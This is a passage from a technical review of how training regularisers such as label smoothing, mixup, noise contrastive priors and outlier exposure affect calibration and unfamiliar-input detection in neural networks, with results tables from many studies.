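Outlier exposure trains the network towards a uniform target on outliers, and label smoothing mixes the same target into the labels of familiar images. On this reading, label smoothing teaches the network to treat familiar images a little like outliers. This explains why confidence falls on familiar images, but the explanation is incomplete because, as with mixup, an equal drop on all images would leave AUROC unchanged.

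### What the soft labels contain

Lee and Cheon's second experiment shows that soft labels do not have to harm detection. They fine-tuned a teacher network by outlier exposure, with Tiny-ImageNet as the outliers. Then they trained student networks on familiar images only, using the teacher's predictions as soft labels. The AUROC values were:

| Unfamiliar images | Teacher | Student with the same architecture | Smaller student (DenseNet) |
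|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.28% | 90.95% | 93.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.16% | 96.03% | 96.61% |
| SVHN | 94.19% | 94.50% | 94.19% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The students detected unfamiliar images about as well as their teacher, or better, although they had never trained on an outlier. They also recovered the accuracy the teacher had lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.6% for the original network, 75.6% for the teacher and 76.8% for the student. The student was better calibrated than either, with an ECE of 10.6% compared with 12.1% and 14.8%.

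Unlike smoothed labels, a teacher's labels can reflect how ambiguous each image is. The teacher might give a blurry cat 0.7 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and a clear one 0.99 for "cat". Label smoothing would give both photographs the same target. Lee and Cheon point out that label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher that predicts the uniform distribution for every familiar image. But their good labels depended on a teacher trained on outliers, and they leave open how to produce such labels without such a teacher.

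Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to find out which part of label smoothing does the harm. Smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target and also caps the target for the correct class. Xu and colleagues kept the equal treatment of wrong classes and dropped the cap. Their loss is

−log p_y + c · (standard deviation of the probabilities of all classes except the top one)

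where c is a constant, usually 5. They apply the second term only to training images that the network already classifies correctly. It is zero whenever the remaining classes have equal probabilities, however high the confidence is.

They split each of five image collections into known and unknown classes and scored the networks with OSCR, a measure similar to AUROC that credits a known image only if the network also classifies it correctly. With the largest logit as the score, the average OSCR was 90.5% for one-hot labels, 84.8% for label smoothing and 90.8% for the adaptive method. On photographs of diseased rice leaves, smoothing raised accuracy on the known diseases from 97.9% to 98.3% but lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence for unknown diseases from 92.4% to 81.2%. The adaptive method's AUROC was 92.5%.

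On Tiny-ImageNet, however, smoothing made almost no difference, and it slightly improved a score based on the size of the network's gradients. The adaptive method's advantage over one-hot labels is also small, so it is mainly useful as a diagnosis. It suggests that equal probabilities for the wrong classes do little harm as long as confidence in the correct class can rise freely.

This may seem to conflict with Lee and Cheon, who attribute good or bad detection to the probabilities given to the wrong classes. But the outlier-trained teacher and the adaptive method both let confidence in the correct class vary between training images, whereas label smoothing sets the same target for easy and hard images.

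### Tracing the loss in a newer training recipe

Developers often combine many changes to training, which makes it hard to tell which one affects detection. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) separated the effects of these changes for torchvision, a widely used library of trained image classifiers. The newer torchvision version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, has an ImageNet accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.2% for the older version. But when the largest logit is used as the score, its AUROC for detecting unseen classes is 72.8%, compared with 83.0% for the older version, a drop of about ten percentage points, or 12% in relative terms.

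The newer recipe includes label smoothing, mixup, random erasing (blanking out patches of the images), other random edits such as changes in brightness, longer training, a different weight decay and averaging of the network's weights over time. Xiong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 200 ImageNet classes with one of these changes at a time. Only label smoothing and mixup greatly reduced AUROC. Mixup lowered it from 87.0% to 84.0% while raising accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9%. Random erasing and the other edits, which leave the labels unchanged, had little effect.

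Xiong and colleagues measured what happens to unfamiliar images, which Lee and Cheon's explanation leaves out. Label smoothing and mixup reduced the largest logit on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but by a greater fraction on familiar ones. Suppose a familiar image has a largest logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If both shrink by 40%, they become 6 and 4.8, and the order is unchanged. If the familiar logit shrinks by 40% but the unfamiliar one by only 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the unfamiliar image now looks more familiar. Xiong and colleagues prove that this kind of unequal shrinking can lower AUROC but never raise it.

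The suppression gradient may explain the inequality. A network classifies most training images correctly, so smoothing directly lowers their largest logits. Images of unseen classes never enter the loss, so their logits change only as a side effect.

The claim by Hafner and colleagues is often too mild for unseen classes, because softened labels make these classes harder to detect than they are with ordinary training.

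### Where the information is lost

KNN, a score that uses only distances between internal representations, was much less sensitive to the change of recipe. It measures how far an image's features, the activations in the last hidden layer, lie from those of its k-th nearest training image. Xiong and colleagues compared it with one score based on logits alone and two that combine features and logits, ASH and NNGuide. ASH removes some feature activations and rescales others before computing the logits. NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images. The figures are AUROC for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

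| Score | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| KNN | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

KNN lost less than one point, while ASH fell almost to chance. The newer network's features therefore still separate familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well, and most of the decline occurs when the last layer turns those features into logits.

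The last column shows the results of a direct test, in which Xiong and colleagues froze the features and retrained only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup. This method, AugDelete, takes little compute because the network processes each training image only once. It brought the largest-logit score back to the level of the older recipe, while accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%. A tenth of the training images was enough for most of the improvement.

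But retraining the last layer repairs only part of the damage. With the threshold on the largest logit set so that 95% of familiar images pass, 53% of unfamiliar images also pass under the older recipe and 85% under the newer one. Retraining lowers the 85% to 63%. On the 200-class problem, the newer recipe reduced AUROC by 4.2 points and retraining recovered 2.8 of them, so some of the loss must be in the features.

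Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of such a loss. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, froze its features and fitted a new last layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from one-hot training and 74.6% with those from label smoothing. MaxSup nearly avoided the drop, at 81.0%. Smoothing also packed each class more tightly, as Müller and colleagues had observed. But tightness can't fully explain the drop, because a penalty on the overall size of the logits left each class about as spread out as MaxSup did, slightly less on training images and slightly more on new ones, yet produced the features that transferred worst, at 72.4%.

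The large drop in this test is compatible with the small drop for KNN because the two tasks need different information. Classifying CIFAR-10 images requires features that distinguish the new classes from one another. KNN can detect unfamiliar images as long as their features are far enough from those of the training images, even if the unfamiliar images all have the same features.

Xiong and colleagues' second method, AugRevise, also avoids the damage, but does so during training. It keeps the random erasing and edits, drops label smoothing and changes how mixup works. Like RegMixup, it trains on clean images as well as blends. It adds a term that compares the sum of the exponentiated logits for a clean image with the same sum for a blend. For an even blend, the term encourages the clean image's sum to be twice as large. Finally, AugRevise retrains the last layer on clean images.

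On the 200-class problem, AugRevise had an AUROC of 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for both the older recipe and RegMixup, and slightly higher accuracy than either. Adding label smoothing back lowered its AUROC to 87.2%. On the full ImageNet, AugRevise improved on the older recipe on both measures, with 84.8% AUROC and 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was well below the newer recipe's 80.9%.

A wider comparison suggests that how well a detection score works depends on the training recipe. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detection scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. On average, AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached that of the original network, then declined slightly. The particular combination of recipe and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the recipe or the score did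 alone. Mixup and the newer torchvision recipe were among those that narrowed the range of the largest logits. This harmed scores based on outputs more than scores based on distances or feature statistics.

In the same experiments, however, the KNN distance score was worse than softmax confidence at separating right from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 63% compared with about 85%. KNN was better at separating unseen classes from misclassified familiar images, with an AUROC of 84% compared with 68% for confidence. A smoothed network that has to reject both its own mistakes and unseen classes may therefore need two scores, such as normalised logits for the mistakes and distances for the unseen classes.

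## Comparisons of the methods under increasing shift

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of one or two regularisers, each with its own networks, data and settings. A few have compared several methods on the same tests. If the methods help only with interpolation, as Hafner and colleagues argued, their benefits for uncertainty should fade as test inputs move away from the training data.

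### An early comparison on CIFAR-100

In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained PyramidNet-200, a 200-layer network, on CIFAR-100 with many regularisers and combinations of them. They measured its error rate on ordinary and corrupted test images, its ECE, and how often a detector based on confidence failed to tell test images from unfamiliar inputs. This detection error is an average over seven sets of unfamiliar inputs, five of photographs and two of random noise. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

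| Training method | Error, ordinary images | Error, corrupted images | ECE | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 45.11 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 46.50 | 2.51 | 17.59 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 42.81 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| Gaussian input noise | 19.49 | 42.01 | 9.79 | 25.16 |
| CutMix | 14.23 | 49.83 | 4.92 | 10.95 |

As in the results of Pinto and colleagues, mixup improved accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images but made detection much worse. Thulasidasan and colleagues had found a large gain for mixup on random noise. The averages don't show whether that gain recurred here, but if it did, it was far too small to offset the losses on photographs.

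Input noise helped only on corrupted images, and almost all of the benefit was on noise corruptions, which include the kind of noise used in training. Error fell from 74.6% to 54.6% on these corruptions, barely changed on digital artefacts, and rose slightly on blur and weather effects.

CutMix improved accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. It is closely related to mixup, though not one of the five regularisers, and pastes images together instead of blending them. Its result therefore counts against any blanket claim that regularisers that need little compute do nothing for uncertainty outside the training distribution. However, CutMix also had the highest error on corrupted images, so better detection did not bring better handling of covariate shift.

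However, the detection results are fragile. Chun and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they chose the best threshold for each method separately, which a user could do only with examples of the unfamiliar inputs. When they combined CutMix with ShakeDrop, which adds random disturbances inside the network, the detection error rose from 11.0% to 19.8%, about the same as with ShakeDrop alone. Label smoothing lowered the detection error in six of eight training recipes and raised it in the other two, by up to 11 points in either direction. Chun and colleagues concluded that label smoothing helps detection, but the better-controlled experiments by Lee and Cheon and by Xiong and colleagues suggest that it makes detection worse.

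The calibration results were more consistent. Label smoothing lowered the ECE in all four recipes without blended labels and raised it in all four with mixup or CutMix. Adding it to mixup, for example, raised the ECE from 7.9% to 15.2%. Chun and colleagues explain that blended labels already lower confidence, so smoothing them as well lowers it too far.

### Calibration as the shift grows

Standard sets of corrupted images come in several levels of severity, so researchers can measure calibration as the shift grows. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues established this kind of test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 study found that temperature scaling works on familiar data but often fails under even moderate shift. It fails because its single constant is chosen on familiar data and stays the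 same when accuracy falls.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) used label smoothing and mixup as baselines for their own calibration method. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on new questions from the same set and on three other sets. The table gives the ECE.

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Label smoothing | Mixup |
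|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 6.7% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 18.3% | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 25.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |

Label smoothing removed 41% of the calibration error on familiar questions, 26% on SciQ and 14% on CommonsenseQA. It removed none on ARC-Challenge, where it also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 76.2%. The relative benefit shrank under shift, as Hafner and colleagues' argument would suggest, but persisted on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. In percentage points, calibration error fell more on CommonsenseQA than on familiar questions, but the model remained badly overconfident there.

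The improvement on SciQ also depends on how calibration error is measured. With bins containing equal numbers of predictions, label smoothing raised the error from 6.6% to 7.7%. Mixup had a small effect throughout, including on the familiar questions.

### Changes of hospital, camera and drawing style

Artificial blur and noise are easy to produce, but results on them do not always hold for shifts that arise in practice. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore used eight image collections with more realistic changes.

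| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Two collections of everyday photographs, with 17 and 30 classes | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups of the same classes |
| Tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, with different staining |
| Chest X-rays, healthy or diseased | One collection | Another, with different scanners and patients |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | One collection | Two others, from different countries |
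| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner | Other scanners and another image format |
| Wild animals, 182 classes | Cameras in some places | Cameras in other places |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches |

The classes stay the same in every case, so each image still has a correct answer. In four of the eight collections, the shift also changes how common each class is.

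Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks. Some started from random weights and covered six architectures, while others started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad datasets. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with label smoothing (ε = 0.05), an entropy penalty (β = 0.1), both together, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. They kept these strengths the same for all eight datasets, because a developer would not have the shifted data to tune them on.

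For networks trained from random weights, combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight collections. On the two collections of everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. The combination also had the lowest Brier score in six collections. This score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, summed over classes and averaged over images, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Neither method alone was as consistent, and accuracy was similar for all the losses. Among networks that started from foundation models, the combination was best calibrated under shift in six of the eight collections, though its calibration on familiar data was often worse.

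The mathematics of the two penalties suggests why the combination works better. Suppose the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, and let z be the logit gap between the correct class and the others. The loss with both penalties is lowest when

p + βp(1 − p)z = 1 − ε + ε/K

With 30 classes and the strengths used in the study, the ideal confidence on a training image is 99.9% for the entropy penalty alone, 95.2% for label smoothing alone and 90.2% for both. One-hot labels push predictions close to certainty, where an entropy penalty has almost no effect. Label smoothing stops the predictions short of certainty, so the entropy penalty can reduce confidence further.

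The combination may not be necessary. Label smoothing alone with ε = 0.1, the usual setting, has an ideal confidence of 90.3%, almost the same as the combination. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed ε at 0.05 because it gave the best average calibration on familiar data, so their results do not show whether stronger smoothing alone would have done as well.

### Corrections after training

Roschewitz and colleagues also corrected each network's confidence after training. Besides temperature scaling, they tried isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from confidence to accuracy, and energy-based calibration, which calculates a separate temperature for each input from the sum of its exponentiated logits.

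They then fitted each correction using some images unrelated to the task as well. These were close-up photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images in the calibration set, each labelled with equal probability for every class. For temperature scaling, they chose the single temperature T that minimised the cross-entropy over the familiar images and the textures together. A higher temperature fits the textures better, because it makes the predictions more even and so closer to their labels.

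Correcting confidence with texture images gave the best calibration under shift, even for mammograms and X-rays, which look nothing like textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a method designed for shifted data. Networks trained with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty did about as well under shift without any correction. But after correction, no training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise that anyone who corrects confidence after training doesn't need regularisers for calibration.

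On several collections, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data. This trade-off is a clue to how these methods work.

### General caution and recognition of unfamiliar inputs

A method can improve calibration under shift by making a network less confident about everything. Suppose three networks differ only in their confidence and make identical predictions, which are right for 90% of sharp photographs and 70% of blurred ones.

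| Network | Confidence, sharp | Confidence, blurred | ECE, sharp | ECE, blurred | ECE, blurred, after recalibration on sharp photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% | 95% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Cautious about everything | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Responsive to blur | 90% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cautious network is much better calibrated on blurred photographs than the overconfident one, even though it is as confident on them as on sharp ones. Its confidence was too low for sharp photographs, and blurring brings its accuracy down towards that level. With only two classes, its Brier score on blurred photographs is also better, at 0.44 compared with 0.55, so neither better calibration nor a better Brier score proves that a network recognises unfamiliar inputs.

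One way to tell the two effects apart is to recalibrate every network on sharp photographs, as in the last column. This brings the confidence of both the overconfident and the cautious network to 90% and removes the cautious network's advantage, while the responsive network keeps its own. Another way is to use confidence to separate sharp photographs from blurred ones, which gives an AUROC of 50% for the overconfident and cautious networks and 100% for the responsive one. A third is to pool familiar and shifted images and reject the least confident predictions. Xia and colleagues did this with photographs and sketches, and found that label smoothing increased the number of accepted mistakes.

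The corrected results of Roschewitz and colleagues approximate the recalibration test. After temperature scaling on familiar data, the networks trained with label smoothing and an entropy penalty had no consistent advantage under shift. Most of their original advantage therefore probably came from lower confidence on all images. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study did not measure selective accuracy or how well confidence separated familiar from shifted images.

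The success of temperature scaling with textures is clearer evidence that lowering confidence on all images can be enough, because the method uses one constant for every image and cannot adjust for anything unusual about a particular one. For the tissue slides and chest X-rays, which have only two classes each, it leaves the order of confidences unchanged, so its better calibration there cannot help a hospital decide which images to send to a specialist first.

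Methods that adjust to each image added surprisingly little. Energy-based calibration did not significantly outperform the other corrections when all of them used the same textures. Roschewitz and colleagues also tried density-aware calibration, which sets the temperature for each image based on its distance from known images in the network's internal representation. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many other collections.

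Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks under shift, whichever correction was used. Calibrating each member before averaging the predictions worked better on shifted data, while calibrating the average worked better on familiar data. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree, so an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on familiar data. Texture images often worsened the calibration of ensembles even under shift, perhaps because they lowered confidence that was already low enough. This would be the same overshoot Chun and colleagues saw when they added label smoothing to mixup.

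### Calibration without recognition

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove exactly when calibration carries over from familiar data to data with a covariate shift. For every confidence level s, the following averages must be equal:

average of P(correct | x) over familiar inputs with confidence s = average of P(correct | x) over shifted inputs with confidence s

A network can meet the condition without detecting the shift. In one example, familiar inputs cluster around −0.5 on a line and new inputs around +0.5. Both the classifier's confidence and its true chance of being right depend only on the distance from zero. At −1 and at +1, the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.75 and is right half the time. Its calibration error is the same for both sources of data, even though its confidence can't be used to tell an input from its mirror image.

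Lehmann and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every input the overall frequency of each class is calibrated on average, but its predictions don't distinguish the inputs it is likely to get wrong. They studied this problem in satellite and aerial images, using 16 pretrained networks and simulated disturbances such as cloud. They trained only a small classifier on top of each network and did not test any of the five regularisers.

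Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for the loss of calibration under these disturbances. A Gaussian process classifier fitted to the networks' features roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, as would be expected if it had lower confidence on all images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a system that rejected low-confidence predictions would still have accepted nearly all predictions.

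Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ImageNet. On two collections where all the networks received the same colour images, both groups had an ECE of about 2% in clear conditions, but at the third level of cloud it was 44% for the satellite and aerial group and 25% for the ImageNet group. The internal representations of the satellite and aerial networks moved less under corruption than those of the ImageNet networks but lost just as much useful information. Input noise and VAT also encourage a network to change little when its input changes, so this result is a reason not to treat stability as a sign of good uncertainty estimates.

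### Unseen classes

Lowering confidence across all inputs does not help detect unseen classes, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty estimation and uses it to compare 23 methods. Of the five regularisers, the comparison includes only label smoothing. The table gives averages over three runs. The first row is the accuracy of accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection rates.

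| Measure | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, label smoothing | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accepted predictions | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| AUROC, unseen classes similar to the known ones | 87.2% | 76.7% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| AUROC, very different images | 91.2% | 83.0% | 77.9% | 77.7% |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing tripled the average error rate among accepted predictions, from 0.7% to 2.1%, and substantially reduced AUROC for both kinds of unfamiliar image. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs. Temperature scaling left all three measures about the same or slightly better. These results agree with Lee and Cheon's and are more reliable than Chun and colleagues' finding that label smoothing helps detection.

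On ImageNet, detection hardly changed. One likely reason is that Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned these networks for 20 passes through the data, starting from torchvision's default ResNet-50 weights. Those weights come from the newer recipe that Xiong and colleagues studied, which includes label smoothing and mixup. That recipe had probably already done much of the damage to the standard network.

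Rejection got worse on ImageNet, but label smoothing may not be the only cause. Temperature scaling also lowered the accuracy of accepted predictions there, from 92.7% to 91.4%, although it should change the order of predictions only slightly. The benchmark's uncertainty score may be sensitive to the overall level of confidence when there are 1,000 classes.

Label smoothing did better in active learning, the main task Hafner and colleagues had in mind. Hofman and colleagues started with a small labelled set and repeatedly requested labels for the examples whose two most likely classes had the closest probabilities. On a dataset of handwritten capital letters described by numerical features, accuracy averaged over all rounds was 97.1% with label smoothing and 95.9% without it. Ordinary training on randomly chosen examples gave 93.4%, so most of the improvement over this baseline came from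 choosing examples near the boundaries between classes. On an artificial dataset and on CIFAR-10, the gains from label smoothing were about the size of the variation between runs. The unlabelled examples came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment still tested interpolation.

None of these comparisons includes VAT or tests an entropy penalty alone on unseen classes. Roschewitz and colleagues tested the entropy penalty alone, but only on images of known classes. Hofman and colleagues list it among the methods their library does not yet offer.

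Chun and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing, the closest substitute for VAT in their comparison. It finds a small change to an image that increases the loss, then penalises the difference between the logits for the original and the changed image. Combined with label smoothing, it lowered the ECE from 8.0% to 6.7% but raised the detection error from 18.1% to 21.6%. It also raised the error on ordinary test images from 16.5% to 24.8%. VAT usually reduces that error, so the result is weak evidence about how VAT would affect detection.

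## Training a model to be uncertain outside its data

The five regularisers do not control a network's confidence far from the data. To control it, a method has to train the network on a target for unfamiliar inputs or change how the network computes its output. The noise contrastive prior (NCP) of Hafner and colleagues adds such a target at the same perturbed inputs that ordinary noise training uses.

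Suppose a network predicts flight delays, and one flight in the training data arrived 20 minutes late. With input noise, the network trains on slightly altered details of that flight, and the target stays at 20 minutes. With an NCP, it trains on the same altered details, but the target is a wide distribution centred on 20 minutes.

### The NCP loss

The network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and x̃ = x + e for a training input with Gaussian noise added. The loss is

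−average of log p(y | x) + γ · average of KL(N(y, σ_y²) ‖ N(μ(x̃), σ(x̃)²))

The first term is the usual loss on the training data. The second has three settings. The noise scale σ_x, the standard deviation of e, determines how far the perturbed inputs lie from the real ones. The output width σ_y is the uncertainty the network should have at those inputs, and γ is the weight of the second term.

For two normal distributions, the KL divergence is

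log(σ/σ_y) + (σ_y² + (y − μ)²)/(2σ²) − ½

Ordinary noise training would instead minimise, at the same input,

log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

Apart from constants, the two losses differ only by σ_y²/(2σ²). Without this term, the best σ is the size of the network's error, so it shrinks to zero as the network learns to predict 20 minutes at the perturbed inputs. With the term, the best variance is σ_y² + (y − μ)². If σ_y is 10 minutes, a network with exactly the right mean should predict a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and one that is off by 5 minutes should predict 11.2.

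Hafner and colleagues centred the wide distribution on the true label, rather than on a fixed value such as a delay of zero, so that the mean would still carry over to new inputs. They note that this choice corresponds to the noise training of Matsuoka and An. The NCP therefore trains the mean as input noise does, and changes only the width.

Many perturbed inputs land among real ones, where the first term of the loss favours a narrow prediction. For a very flexible network, the best variance at x is roughly

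s² + σ_y² · γq(x) / (p(x) + γq(x))

where s² is the noise in the outcome, p(x) is the density of real inputs and q(x) is the density of perturbed ones. In the middle of plentiful data, p and q are about equal, and with γ = 0.1 the NCP adds 9% of σ_y² to the variance. Just outside the data p is close to zero, so it adds nearly all of σ_y². Much farther out, q is close to zero as well and the loss has almost no influence, as with ordinary input noise.

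Hafner and colleagues' main model was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They applied the wide target only to the uncertainty about the mean, which is epistemic, and used the network to estimate the noise in the outcome separately. They also tested a simpler model that learns to distinguish real inputs from perturbed ones and switches to a wide distribution for the perturbed ones.

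### Active learning and flight delays

The first experiment was a regression task with one input. The true curve was a sine wave on a slight slope, and the outcomes became noisier as the input grew. Labels were available only within two separate bands, and Hafner and colleagues tested the models on unseen points. Each model started with ten labels and gained one every 1,000 passes through its data. The selection rule favoured points where the model's epistemic uncertainty was high compared with the expected noise.

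The main score was the negative log predictive density, the regression counterpart of cross-entropy. It includes the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so a confident mistake can raise it enormously. For example, an error of 1.5 with a predicted standard deviation of 0.0001 would add about 110 million. An ordinary network averaged about 130 million, and a Bayesian network without the NCP averaged 10.3. Both overfitted badly while they had few labels. The networks with an NCP improved steadily as they gained labels, and finished with better scores and smaller errors than either of the others.

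The second experiment used 700,000 flights for training and 100,000 later flights for testing, with eight facts about each flight. The models again started with ten labels and added ten at a time. On the flights they had labels for, the Bayesian networks scored about equally well with and without an NCP. On the later flights, the scores of the models without an NCP kept getting worse, while the models with one scored much better.

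Hafner and colleagues also trained on all 700,000 labels at once. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Negative log predictive density | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 4.89 | 26.57 |
| Bayesian network | 4.38 | 24.59 |
| Bayesian network with NCP | 4.38 | 24.71 |
| Simpler model with NCP | 4.38 | 24.68 |

"Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty" presents its result as a large improvement on published results, but the Bayesian network did just as well without the NCP. The paper acknowledges that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when there is plenty of training data similar to the test data.

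The loss in accuracy can be larger than this table suggests. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, compared nine methods on 24 regression problems, some with a gap cut into the training data. The Bayesian network without an NCP had the smallest average error on eight problems and gave the outcomes the highest probability on eleven. With an NCP, those counts were zero and two. Segonne and colleagues attribute this to the NCP training the mean and the uncertainty together. Their explanation is consistent with Bishop's analysis, because keeping the old label at perturbed inputs flattens the predicted curve.

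### Whether doubt spreads outward

A noise contrastive prior (NCP) trains the network only near its data. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that this is enough in practice, because high uncertainty at the boundary of the training distribution will spread to everything beyond it. It did in their one-dimensional example. Segonne and colleagues saw the same in a small regression problem. Without extra inputs, the predicted uncertainty levelled off at an arbitrary value outside the data. Adding artificial inputs close to the data was enough to bring it to the intended level farther out as well.

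The Bayesian network's structure probably helps. Let φ(x) be the activations in its last hidden layer and S the covariance matrix of its output weights. The variance of the predicted mean is then φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). The networks used leaky ReLUs, so far from the data the activations usually grow in proportion to distance, and the variance grows with its square. The same is true without an NCP, but if S is tiny, the variance starts near zero. On this account, the NCP sets the uncertainty at the boundary of the data, and the architecture makes it grow with distance. An ordinary ReLU softmax classifier has no such mechanism, and by the high-confidence theorem it still becomes nearly certain far from the data, whatever its target was at the boundary.

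The results were not very sensitive to the noise variance, which Hafner and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 1.0. On the flight data, the NCP reduced the Bayesian network's error at every setting and gave the best log score at every setting below 0.6. In the one-dimensional problem, it worked consistently once the variance was at least 0.3. With very small noise, the perturbed inputs are so close to the real ones that the wide target conflicts with the data instead of applying outside it.

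But these problems had only one and eight inputs, and the hypothesis does not seem to hold for photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) cite the NCP in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and describe trying to train an image classifier to be uncertain on noisy copies of its training images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. Independent noise on thousands of pixels leaves a grain that is easy to recognise, so a network can become uncertain about grainy images while staying confident about a clean photograph of an unfamiliar object. Hafner and colleagues suggested trying correlated noise, such as mixup, for images.

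### Noise images and the worst points near them

Hein and colleagues also trained on noise, but used images that no longer resembled any training example. They shuffled the pixels of training images to make half of them and drew the other half at random, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), minimises

cross-entropy on training images + λ · average of log max_k p_k(z)

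where z is a noise image. The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. With λ = 1, half of each training batch consists of noise.

Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), starts from the noise image z and changes each pixel by at most 0.3 to find the nearby image where the network is most confident. It then trains the network towards an even guess on that image. VAT uses a similar search, but it starts from a real image and trains the network to keep its prediction.

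These are the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. "Worst-case noise" means noise images altered to maximise the network's confidence, using a longer search than in training.

| Measure | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| AUROC, SVHN house numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| AUROC, ImageNet photographs | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
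| AUROC, noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC, worst-case noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |

Both methods made noise and house numbers much easier to detect, but neither helped with photographs of unseen classes. CEDA also failed completely on worst-case noise, so training on random noise images did not make the network reliably uncertain even on images very close to them. The network trained on house numbers benefited more widely, and with ACET its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 93.8% to 97.3%. Test error rose by at most 0.8 percentage points, for CEDA on CIFAR-100.

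ACET delays high confidence far from the data but can't prevent it. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. With ACET, the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network.

### Real outliers

Outlier exposure, which Lee and Cheon compared with label smoothing, trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on real outliers instead of noise. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers this way for a few passes. For the CIFAR networks, they took outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. For the text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia. The unfamiliar test data came from other sources.

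| Training data | AUROC, standard | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
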